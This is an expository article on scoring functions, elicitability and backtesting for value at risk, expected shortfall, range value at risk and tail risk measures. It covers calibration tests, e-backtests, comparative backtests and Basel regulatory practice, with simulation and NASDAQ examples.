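A strictly consistent score can also be used to estimate a model's parameters, by finding the values that minimise the average score on past data. Before the joint scores were available, estimating expected shortfall usually meant modelling the whole loss distribution, or at least its tail. Andrew Patton, Johanna Ziegel and Rui Chen (2019) used the degree-zero score in *Dynamic semiparametric models for expected shortfall (and Value-at-Risk)*. Their models let value at risk and expected shortfall change over time with past data, without assuming a particular shape for the full loss distribution. They proved that, under regularity conditions, the estimates converge to the true parameters and are approximately normal in large samples.

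A simple model shows one advantage of degree 0. Suppose an analyst already has a volatility forecast s for each day and sets r₁ = as and r₂ = es, with the same constants a and e every day. Writing S₀ for the degree-zero score with G = 0,

S₀(as, es, x) = S₀(a, e, x/s) + log s.

The last term does not depend on a or e, so the analyst is in effect scoring the standardised losses x/s, which gives calm and volatile days equal weight. A score of degree ½ would weight each day by √s, so volatile days would have more influence on the estimates.

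### Range value at risk

A single sufficiently large loss can raise an estimate of expected shortfall by any amount. Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo proposed a more robust alternative, range value at risk, which is the average of the values at risk between two levels α and β. With levels of 97.5 and 99.5 per cent, for example, it does not depend on the size of losses in the worst 0.5 per cent of cases. This makes it robust, but they showed that a robust measure cannot be coherent.

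Range value at risk is law-invariant, homogeneous and cash-additive. Like expected shortfall, it lacks convex level sets. Adding the value at risk at only one of its two levels does not repair this, but Fissler and Ziegel (2021), in *On the elicitability of range value at risk*, prove that adding both does. Their argument starts from the identity

RVaR = ((1 − α)ES_α − (1 − β)ES_β)/(β − α).

Each expected shortfall is a minimum, so range value at risk is a difference between two minima. Let r₁ and r₂ be the forecasts of value at risk at levels α and β, and let r₃ be the forecast of range value at risk. Define

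D(r₁, r₂, x) = ((1 − α)L_α(r₁, x) − (1 − β)L_β(r₂, x))/(β − α),

where the subscripts give the level used in L. The third component of the identification function is r₃ − D(r₁, r₂, x), and the scores are

K(r₃) + K′(r₃)(D(r₁, r₂, x) − r₃) plus a quantile score for r₁ and another for r₂.

The minus sign in D makes these scores harder to construct than those for expected shortfall. If K′(r₃) is positive, the part with L_β gives a wrong r₂ a better score than the correct one, so the quantile score for r₂ must outweigh this effect. If K′(r₃) is negative, the same problem arises for r₁. The quantile scores can outweigh these effects for all forecasts only if K′ is bounded above and below.

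No homogeneous score meets this requirement. Homogeneity would again make K″ a negative multiple of a power of r₃. For b < 1, the slope K′ goes to infinity as r₃ goes to zero, and for b ≥ 1 it decreases without limit as r₃ grows. Only the second problem matters for the pair of value at risk and expected shortfall, where a large positive slope is harmless. Scores that respect shifts also fail, because their K′ must be linear in r₃ and is therefore unbounded. A list of homogeneous risk measures can thus be elicitable without having a homogeneous score.

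Fissler and Ziegel suggest bounded slopes such as K′(r₃) = −(β − α)tanh(r₃/2), together with the pinball loss for each quantile. The value of tanh(r₃/2) depends on the currency, so an evaluator who uses it must keep to one unit of money.

Homogeneity can be restored if the bank also forecasts a fourth number, the expected shortfall at level β, and both expected shortfalls are finite and positive. The identity then gives the expected shortfall at level α. The evaluator can score the two pairs of value at risk and expected shortfall separately, with the same degree b < 1, and add the results. However, expected shortfall requires a tail with a finite mean, whereas range value at risk is finite for every distribution if α and β lie strictly between 0 and 1.

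### Tail risk measures

Expected shortfall is the mean of the worst cases. Other measures apply a different functional to the same cases: the median gives median shortfall, and the standard deviation gives the tail standard deviation. Fissler, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Elicitability and identifiability of tail risk measures*, study this whole class. For a loss with distribution function F, the tail distribution at level α is

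F_α(x) = (F(x) − α)⁺/(1 − α).

A tail risk measure depends only on F_α, and its generator is the functional it applies to F_α. If the generator is identifiable, the tail risk measure and the value at risk at level α are jointly identifiable. An analogous result for elicitability requires a further condition on the generator's score.

A direct calculation shows why. Let S*(r₂, x) be a strictly consistent score for the generator that is smooth in the outcome x, and consider

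S(r₁, r₂, x) = (1 − α)S*(r₂, r₁) + 1{x > r₁}(S*(r₂, x) − S*(r₂, r₁)).

If r₁ is the true value at risk, the expected value is 1 − α times the expected value of S*(r₂, X) under the tail distribution, so the best r₂ is the true tail risk measure. The slope of the expected score in r₁ is

(F(r₁) − α) · ∂S*(r₂, x)/∂x, evaluated at x = r₁.

The first factor changes sign at the value at risk. For the expected score to improve as r₁ approaches that point from either side, the second factor must be positive, so the generator's score must increase with the outcome for every forecast r₂. To meet this condition, one may first add a function of the outcome alone to S*, since this does not affect its consistency.

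For the mean, QLIKE in the form log r + x/r satisfies the condition and produces the degree-zero score for expected shortfall. Squared error does not satisfy it if forecasts can be arbitrarily large, because subtracting x² leaves r² − 2rx. This falls with x at rate 2r, and no single function of x can offset that fall for every r.

The tail expectile is a new example. If a loss is 4 with probability ¼ and 1 otherwise, its tail distribution at level ½ gives 1 and 4 equal probability, so its tail 0.8-expectile is 3.4. Nolde and Ziegel's degree-zero expectile score for positive forecasts already increases with the outcome, so using it as S* gives a joint score for value at risk and the tail expectile whose differences are homogeneous of degree 0.

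Fissler and colleagues also prove the converses, that a tail risk measure is jointly identifiable or elicitable with its quantile only if its generator is identifiable or elicitable, respectively, on a suitable class of distributions. The idea is to start with any distribution that lies above some number m and construct a loss that is drawn from it with probability 1 − α and equals m otherwise. The tail distribution of this loss is the original distribution, so a joint score for the new loss yields a score for the generator at the original distribution.

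The standard deviation is not elicitable, so value at risk alone is not enough to elicit the tail standard deviation. Adding expected shortfall is enough if value at risk is positive. The mean of X² over the worst cases is then the minimum over v ≥ 0 of the expected value of v² + 1{X > v}(X² − v²)/(1 − α), and v equal to value at risk attains this minimum. One can therefore elicit this tail mean jointly with value at risk and expected shortfall, then calculate the tail standard deviation from the tail mean and expected shortfall.

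### Elicitation complexity

Fissler and Ziegel, adapting a definition by Lambert, Pennock and Shoham, define the elicitability order of a risk measure as the length of the shortest elicitable list that contains it. This is the smallest number of values a forecaster must report for a scoring function to exist. Elicitation complexity is a closely related term.

| Risk measure | Numbers needed | A list that works |
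|---|---|---|
| Mean, value at risk, expectile | 1 | The measure itself |
| Variance | 2 | Mean and variance |
| Expected shortfall | 2 | Value at risk and expected shortfall |
| Range value at risk | At most 3 | Two values at risk and range value at risk |
| Weighted average of expected shortfalls at n levels | At most n + 1 | n values at risk and the average |

The last row covers many spectral risk measures. For example, a bank that reports the average of its expected shortfalls at 95 and 99 per cent needs to report alongside it only its values at risk at these two levels, not the two separate expected shortfalls. If the average includes the mean, the bank reports the mean in place of a value at risk. The result does not cover spectral measures that give positive weight to infinitely many levels.

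These counts are meaningful only if the components of the list satisfy a regularity condition, such as changing continuously with the distribution. Otherwise, a forecaster could interleave the decimal digits of several numbers into one. Since a one-to-one transformation preserves elicitability, a single coded number could replace all the values at risk in the table, and no entry would exceed 2.

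## Testing and comparing risk forecasts on data

One can check a bank's forecasts with an identification function and compare two models with a scoring function. Both methods average over a limited number of days, so chance affects the results. A model that passes the check may still forecast worse than another.

### Calibration tests and the Basel count

Forecasts are conditionally calibrated if, every day, the expected value of V(r, X) is zero given what was known the day before. To test this, Nolde and Ziegel multiply each day's V by a number w that was also known the day before. With a single w, their statistic is

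n · (average of wV)² / (average of (wV)²),

where n is the number of days. If the forecasts are right and n is large, it exceeds 3.84 with a probability of about 5 per cent.

Setting w = 1 tests only whether the forecasts are right on average. For value at risk, this means counting the days on which the loss exceeded the forecast. If a bank's 99 per cent forecasts are right, each day's loss exceeds the forecast with probability 1 per cent, independently of earlier days, whatever the distribution of the losses. The number of exceedances in 250 days then has a binomial distribution with mean 2.5.

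The Basel Committee's backtest uses this count. Up to four exceedances in 250 days put a model in the green zone, five to nine in the yellow zone and ten or more in the red zone. A correct model has an 89 per cent chance of being in the green zone and a 0.03 per cent chance of being in the red zone. The test is much weaker at detecting bad models. If losses exceed a model's forecasts on 2 per cent of days, twice as often as they should, the model still has a 44 per cent chance of being in the green zone.

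The count is also the same whether exceedances cluster or are spread out, as *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (2026) points out, although several large losses in a row can deplete a bank's capital quickly. Using the previous day's V as w makes the test sensitive to clustering. But exceedances at the 99 per cent level are so rare that the large-sample approximation can fail. In one of Nolde and Ziegel's simulations, tests that included past values of V rejected every method, even the one that used the true model.

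Passing a calibration test does not show that a model is right, since there may be too little data to reveal its errors. Nolde and Ziegel suggest that a cautious regulator could reverse the burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis that the bank's value at risk is too low and requiring evidence strong enough to reject it.

### Tests of expected shortfall

Alexander McNeil and Rüdiger Frey proposed a test of expected shortfall forecasts in 2000 that uses only the days on which the loss x exceeds the value at risk forecast r₁. The test subtracts the expected shortfall forecast r₂ from each of these losses and divides the difference by the forecast volatility. If r₁ and r₂ are right, the resulting residuals have mean zero.

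In terms of the identification function for the pair, V₁ = 1{x ≤ r₁} − α and V₂ = r₂ − L(r₁, x), the residual before division by volatility is

1{x > r₁}(x − r₂) = (r₂ − r₁)V₁ − (1 − α)V₂.

The test therefore checks one combination of V₁ and V₂, and errors in the two forecasts can cancel. Exponential losses with mean m are an extreme case. Their average loss beyond any threshold v is v + m, so a bank that reports v as its value at risk and v + m as its expected shortfall passes for every v. At the 97.5 per cent level the true pair is (3.69m, 4.69m), but the pair (2m, 3m) also has residuals that average zero. Counting exceedances reveals the error, because losses exceed 2m on 13.5 per cent of days instead of 2.5 per cent.

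One of the tests that Acerbi and Székely proposed responds to both the frequency and the size of the exceedances. It averages

1{x > r₁} · x / ((1 − α)r₂)

over all days, including those without an exceedance. The expected value is 1 if both forecasts are right. For the pair (2m, 3m) it is 5.4. To decide how far from 1 is too far, they simulate losses from the distributions that the bank predicted, so the test requires more than the two reported numbers.

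### Monitoring day by day

These tests fix the number of days in advance. A supervisor who repeats a 5 per cent test every morning has far more than a 5 per cent chance of eventually rejecting a correct model. Wang, Wang and Ziegel (2025), in *E-backtesting*, avoid this problem by turning the test into a sequence of bets against the bank. For expected shortfall, a bet of 1 pays

e = (x − r₁)⁺ / ((1 − α)(r₂ − r₁)).

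A supervisor can test a bank's forecasts of value at risk, r₁, and expected shortfall, r₂, by betting against them each day. The payoff e is the actual excess of the loss over r₁, divided by the expected excess that the two forecasts imply. If r₁ is the true value at risk and r₂ is at least the true expected shortfall, the expected payoff is at most 1. The supervisor starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and stakes a fraction λ of it each day, which multiplies the capital by 1 − λ + λe. If the bank's forecasts are adequate, this capital does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 per cent, by an inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939. The supervisor can therefore check the capital every day and reject the forecasts as soon as it reaches 20.

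Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026), in *On E-Backtesting*, estimate how many days the method needs to detect a bank that reports value at risk correctly but understates the gap between expected shortfall and value at risk. They replace the varying payoffs with a simple win-or-lose bet, which gives an approximate lower bound on the number of days. Suppose the bank reports half the true gap at the 97.5 per cent level. The simplified bet then pays 80 times the stake on one day in 40 and nothing otherwise. The best stake is 1/79 of the capital, so each exceedance doubles the capital and every other day reduces it by about 1.3 per cent. The capital then takes about 610 trading days to grow from 1 to 20.

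A bank cannot hide an understated expected shortfall by misreporting its value at risk, because the expected payoff is above 1 for every reported value at risk r₁ below the reported expected shortfall r₂. But a wrong value at risk can make a correct expected shortfall look too low. Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, derive this from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. For example, if losses are exponential with mean 1 and a bank reports the correct expected shortfall of 4.69 but a value at risk of 3 instead of 3.69, the expected payoff is 1.18. The supervisor's capital can then grow even though the expected shortfall is right.

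Wang and Yu remove the need for a value at risk forecast by computing the capital for every value at risk path that a standard volatility model allows and using the smallest. This protects a bank with correct forecasts if the true path is among those considered, but it makes understated forecasts harder to detect. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Wang and colleagues proved that no non-negative payoff based only on the loss and the expected shortfall forecast has an expected value of at most 1 whenever the forecast is adequate and above 1 whenever it is understated.

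### Comparative backtests

Two forecasters can both be perfectly calibrated and still differ greatly in quality. In a simulation in *Higher order elicitability* (Ziegel, 2017), each day's loss is normal with variance 1, and its mean is drawn that day from a standard normal distribution. An informed forecaster knows the day's mean, while an uninformed one knows only that losses over many days are normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecast correctly, given what they know. At the 99 per cent level, the informed forecaster's value at risk averages 2.33, and the uninformed forecaster always reports 3.29.

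Ziegel simulated 10,000 periods of 250 days. The exceedance test gave the informed forecaster a green result in 89.35 per cent of periods and the uninformed one in 89.33 per cent. Telling the two forecasters apart requires comparing their scores on the same days.

A comparative backtest does this for a bank's internal model and a standard model chosen by the regulator. Each day, one subtracts the standard model's score from the internal model's score. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its estimated standard error, which must allow for dependence between days. Econometricians call this a Diebold–Mariano test. Negative values favour the internal model. There are two possible null hypotheses:

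- The internal model forecasts at least as well as the standard model.
- The internal model forecasts at most as well as the standard model.

A regulator can test either of two null hypotheses: that the bank's model is at least as good as the benchmark, or that it is at most as good. Under the first, the bank passes unless the data show that its model is worse. Under the second, it passes only if the data show that its model is better, so the regulator controls the risk of approving an inferior model. *Expected Shortfall is jointly elicitable with Value at Risk* (Fissler, Ziegel and Gneiting, 2015) proposes using both. At the 5 per cent level, a statistic above 1.64 rejects the first hypothesis and puts the model in the red zone. A statistic below −1.64 rejects the second and puts it in the green zone. Values in between are yellow, meaning that the data do not settle which model is better.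 In the Basel count of exceedances, by contrast, yellow means moderately strong evidence against the bank's model.

In Ziegel's simulation, the informed forecaster's value-at-risk forecasts were rated green against the uninformed standard in 88 per cent of periods and yellow in the rest. With the roles reversed, the uninformed forecaster's forecasts were rated red in 88 per cent of periods and never green. The results for joint forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall were nearly the same.

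### An ideal forecaster against historical estimates

Nolde and Ziegel show how ranking forecasters by a calibration statistic can go wrong. They simulated losses from a GARCH model, in which each day's volatility depends on the previous day's loss and volatility. An ideal forecaster knows the model and the current volatility. Three "historians" use only the last 250, 500 or 1,000 days of losses and report the corresponding sample quantile or the average of the losses beyond it. The table gives the results over 5,000 days for value at risk at 99 per cent and expected shortfall at 97.5 per cent. Lower scores are better.

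| Forecaster | Exceedances of value at risk (target 1%) | Mean score, value at risk | Mean residual, expected shortfall (target 0) | Mean score, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1.08% | 0.0275 | 0.144 | −0.658 |
| Historian, 250 days | 1.42% | 0.0303 | 0.059 | 0.492 |
| Historian, 500 days | 1.20% | 0.0309 | −0.202 | 0.457 |
| Historian, 1,000 days | 0.96% | 0.0302 | −0.446 | 0.466 |

The 1,000-day historian ranks first by exceedance count, and the 250-day historian ranks first by the residuals of McNeil and Frey's test. The ideal forecaster ranks first by a wide margin on both mean scores.

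Chance is part of the explanation. Over 5,000 days, the percentage of exceedances for a correct forecast has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points, so 0.96 and 1.08 per cent are equally compatible with the target. But a historian's errors can also cancel, because her forecasts are too low when volatility rises and too high when it falls, and more data do not prevent this. Over 95,000 days, the exceedance count favours the ideal forecaster, but the mean residual is still closer to zero for the historian who uses 500 days (0.008) than for the ideal forecaster (−0.010). The scores favour the ideal forecaster in this longer sample too.

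A bank that picks the model with an exceedance rate closest to 1 per cent may choose a worse model than a bank that picks the one with the lowest score.

### Realistic models and the NASDAQ

In their main study, Nolde and Ziegel compare nine estimation methods with ideal forecasts on 5,000 simulated days. Each method fits a model of the changing mean and volatility to the previous 500 days, using a normal, Student t or skewed t distribution for the shocks, which are the losses after subtracting the mean and dividing by the volatility. The simulated shocks follow a skewed t distribution. Each method then estimates the tail from the chosen distribution, from the past shocks themselves (filtered historical simulation) or with extreme value theory, which fits a special distribution to the largest shocks.

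For value at risk at 99 per cent, seven of the nine methods passed the simple calibration test. Losses exceeded the forecasts of the method that combined normal shocks with extreme value theory exactly 1 per cent of the time, which was the target, compared with 0.9 per cent for the ideal forecasts. However, the ideal forecasts ranked first by pinball loss, and this method ranked fifth.

One-sided tests can also let through forecasts that are far too high. The method that took expected shortfall directly from the Student t distribution gave an average forecast of 1.78, against 1.30 for the ideal forecasts. It easily passed the one-sided test for value at risk and expected shortfall, which rejects only forecasts that are too low, but ranked ninth out of ten under both scores. A bank using this method would hold over a third more capital than necessary, though a regulator concerned only with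 solvency might not mind.

Scores can also mislead when there is less data. Nolde and Ziegel repeated the exercise on 1,000 simulated series with only 250 days for evaluation. At the 99 per cent level, the ideal forecasts had a lower average pinball loss than a given rival in 70 to 83 per cent of the series, depending on the rival. In one series with an unusually calm evaluation period, the ideal forecasts ranked last and the crude normal model, which understates the tail, ranked first. They found that rankings needed at least 1,000 days to become reasonably stable. *High Dimensional Mean Test for Shrinking Random Variables with Applications to Backtesting* (2026) shows that the usual normal approximation for the comparative test can fail when forecasts for many portfolios are compared at once.

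The study also applied six of the methods to daily losses on the NASDAQ Composite index from 1971 to 2016, evaluating the forecasts on 10,920 days. For value at risk, only the two methods based on extreme value theory passed the simple calibration test, and they also had the best average scores. Losses exceeded the fully normal model's forecasts on 2.3 per cent of days, and the model scored significantly worse than every other method.

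For the pair of value at risk and expected shortfall, a more demanding calibration test rejected the method that combines normal shocks with extreme value theory, but the same method ranked first under the score of degree ½ and second under the score of degree 0. Nolde and Ziegel suggest that the calibration test was sensitive mainly to the assumed distribution, and the scores mainly to how the tail was estimated.

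### What regulators use

Nolde and Ziegel recommended a two-stage procedure to the Basel Committee in 2017. A bank's model would first have to pass a calibration test and would then be compared with a standard model in a backtest. The regulator would need a standard model that produces daily forecasts, which the existing standardised capital formulas do not. They suggested filtered historical simulation with skewed t shocks as a candidate. They also suggested using the score of degree 0 to compare forecasts of value at risk and expected shortfall.

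The Committee's 2019 framework bases capital for banks with internal models on expected shortfall, but it kept the count of value at risk exceedances as its backtest, so the backtest does not check the measure that sets the capital. The framework also added no comparative test, though research on comparative methods has continued. For example, *Standard and comparative e-backtests for general risk measures* (Jiao, Wang and Zhao, 2025) extends the betting approach to comparisons between an internal and a standard model.

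### What the degree of homogeneity changes

The degree b of a homogeneous score determines how much volatile days count, both in comparing forecasts and in estimation. If one day is four times as volatile as another and each of two forecasters makes the same percentage error on both days, the expected difference between their scores is 4ᵇ times as large on the more volatile day. Squared error has degree 2, so the factor is 16, and a few weeks of crisis can decide a comparison that covers years.

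A high degree can also invalidate a comparative backtest, because the test's normal approximation usually requires score differences with finite variance. At degree b, these differences grow like volatility to the power b, so their variance involves volatility to the power 2b. In the GARCH model of the historian example, the expected fourth power of volatility is infinite, so the approximation would not be valid for comparing expectile forecasts by asymmetric squared error, which has degree 2. At degree 0 the volatility cancels, and whether the variance is finite depends only on the distribution of the shocks.

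Andrew Patton and Kevin Sheppard found that, for volatility forecasts, degree 0 also gave these tests the best overall power to detect a difference. For risk measures, the evidence is mixed. In the 250-day simulations for value at risk and expected shortfall, the ideal forecasts beat the Student t model in 95 per cent of series at degree ½ and in 84 per cent at degree 0. They beat the normal model in 85 per cent of series at degree ½ and in 89 per cent at degree 0.

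### Why rankings change between scores

In Nolde and Ziegel's main study, the choice of score sometimes reversed the order of two methods. For the expectile at level 0.99855, the Student t model ranked third under asymmetric squared error and ninth under the score of degree 0. Filtered historical simulation with skewed t shocks ranked eighth under the first score and third under the second.

Patton explained in 2020 that the ranking of two forecasters generally depends on the choice of consistent score if a model is wrong, if its parameters are estimated, or if each forecaster knows something that the other does not. If both use correct models without estimation error, and one knows everything that the other knows, all consistent scores favour the better-informed forecaster in expectation.

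Different information alone is enough, as an example with the mean shows. Suppose each day's loss is 2 + a + b, where a and b are independent, a is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and b is 3.6 with probability 0.1 and −0.4 otherwise. Forecaster A sees only a and forecasts 3 or 1, while forecaster B sees only b and forecasts 5.6 or 1.6. Each reports the correct mean given the information they have.

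| Forecaster | Expected squared error | Expected QLIKE score |
|---|---|---|
| A, who sees a | 1.44 | 0.179 |
| B, who sees b | 1.00 | 0.225 |

Forecast B identifies the rare bad days, which lowers its squared error. Forecast A distinguishes better among ordinary days, which matters more under QLIKE because QLIKE gives more weight to errors at low forecasts.

The Murphy diagram for this example plots the average elementary score at every threshold z. A's curve is lower for thresholds between 1 and 2.35, and B's is lower between 2.35 and 5.6.

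For value at risk at level α, the elementary score is α if the forecast is at or below z and the loss is above z, 1 − α if the forecast is above z and the loss is at or below z, and zero otherwise. At 99 per cent, the penalty for missing a loss above z is 99 times the penalty for a false alarm. For value at risk and expected shortfall together, taking K(r₂) = min(r₂, z) in the joint score gives L(r₁, x) if r₂ is below z, and z otherwise. Mixing these scores over z produces the part of the joint score that depends on K, and the rest comes from the quantile scores.

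Nolde and Ziegel note that in the data examples of Ehm, Gneiting, Jordan and Krüger, one forecaster's curve was almost never lower than another's throughout. Researchers often report several scores. *Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (2025), for instance, uses five, alongside three calibration tests. A regulator who has to pass or fail a bank must choose one score and announce it in advance.

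### Estimation error

Even a bank with the right model has to estimate its parameters, so its forecasts differ from the true risk. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* measures this error for a method that first estimates a volatility model and then computes the expectile of the past shocks. It derives confidence intervals that account for the errors in both steps. In simulations with 500 to 5,000 days of data, the nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the next day's true expectile in 93 to 95 per cent of cases.

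The study then applies the method to Bitcoin, Ethereum, Binance Coin and the euro, all measured in dollars. With all three risk measures set at the 1 per cent tail level, the intervals for the expectile were 66 to 90 per cent as wide as those for value at risk and 35 to 45 per cent as wide as those for expected shortfall. The study concludes that expectiles assess tail risk more robustly than the other two measures.

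But an expectile at this level also requires less capital, and its advantage mostly disappears once capital requirements are comparable. The study also chose the expectile level each day to match the 1 per cent value at risk, and set the expected shortfall level at 2.5 per cent, as regulators do. The table gives the average width of the 95 per cent intervals in percentage points of daily return.

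| Currency | Value at risk | Expected shortfall | Expectile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binance Coin | 7.86 | 6.33 | 7.21 |
| Bitcoin | 4.50 | 5.79 | 7.64 |
| Ethereum | 6.86 | 6.88 | 8.38 |
| Euro | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

The expectile now has the widest intervals for every asset except Binance Coin. Matching the value at risk lowers the expectile's tail level to between 0.32 and 0.47 per cent on average, where the estimate depends more heavily on a few extreme days.

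Estimation error also affects backtests, because a test designed for known parameters may reject a correct model whose estimated parameters are slightly off. *Backtesting High-Dimensional Expected Shortfall* (2026) constructs test statistics whose expected value has zero slope with respect to the parameters at their true values, so small estimation errors have only a second-order effect on that expected value. This correction suits a test that is meant to check whether the bank's model is right. A comparative backtest instead scores the forecasts the bank reported, so estimation error rightly counts against the bank, since its capital depends on those forecasts.
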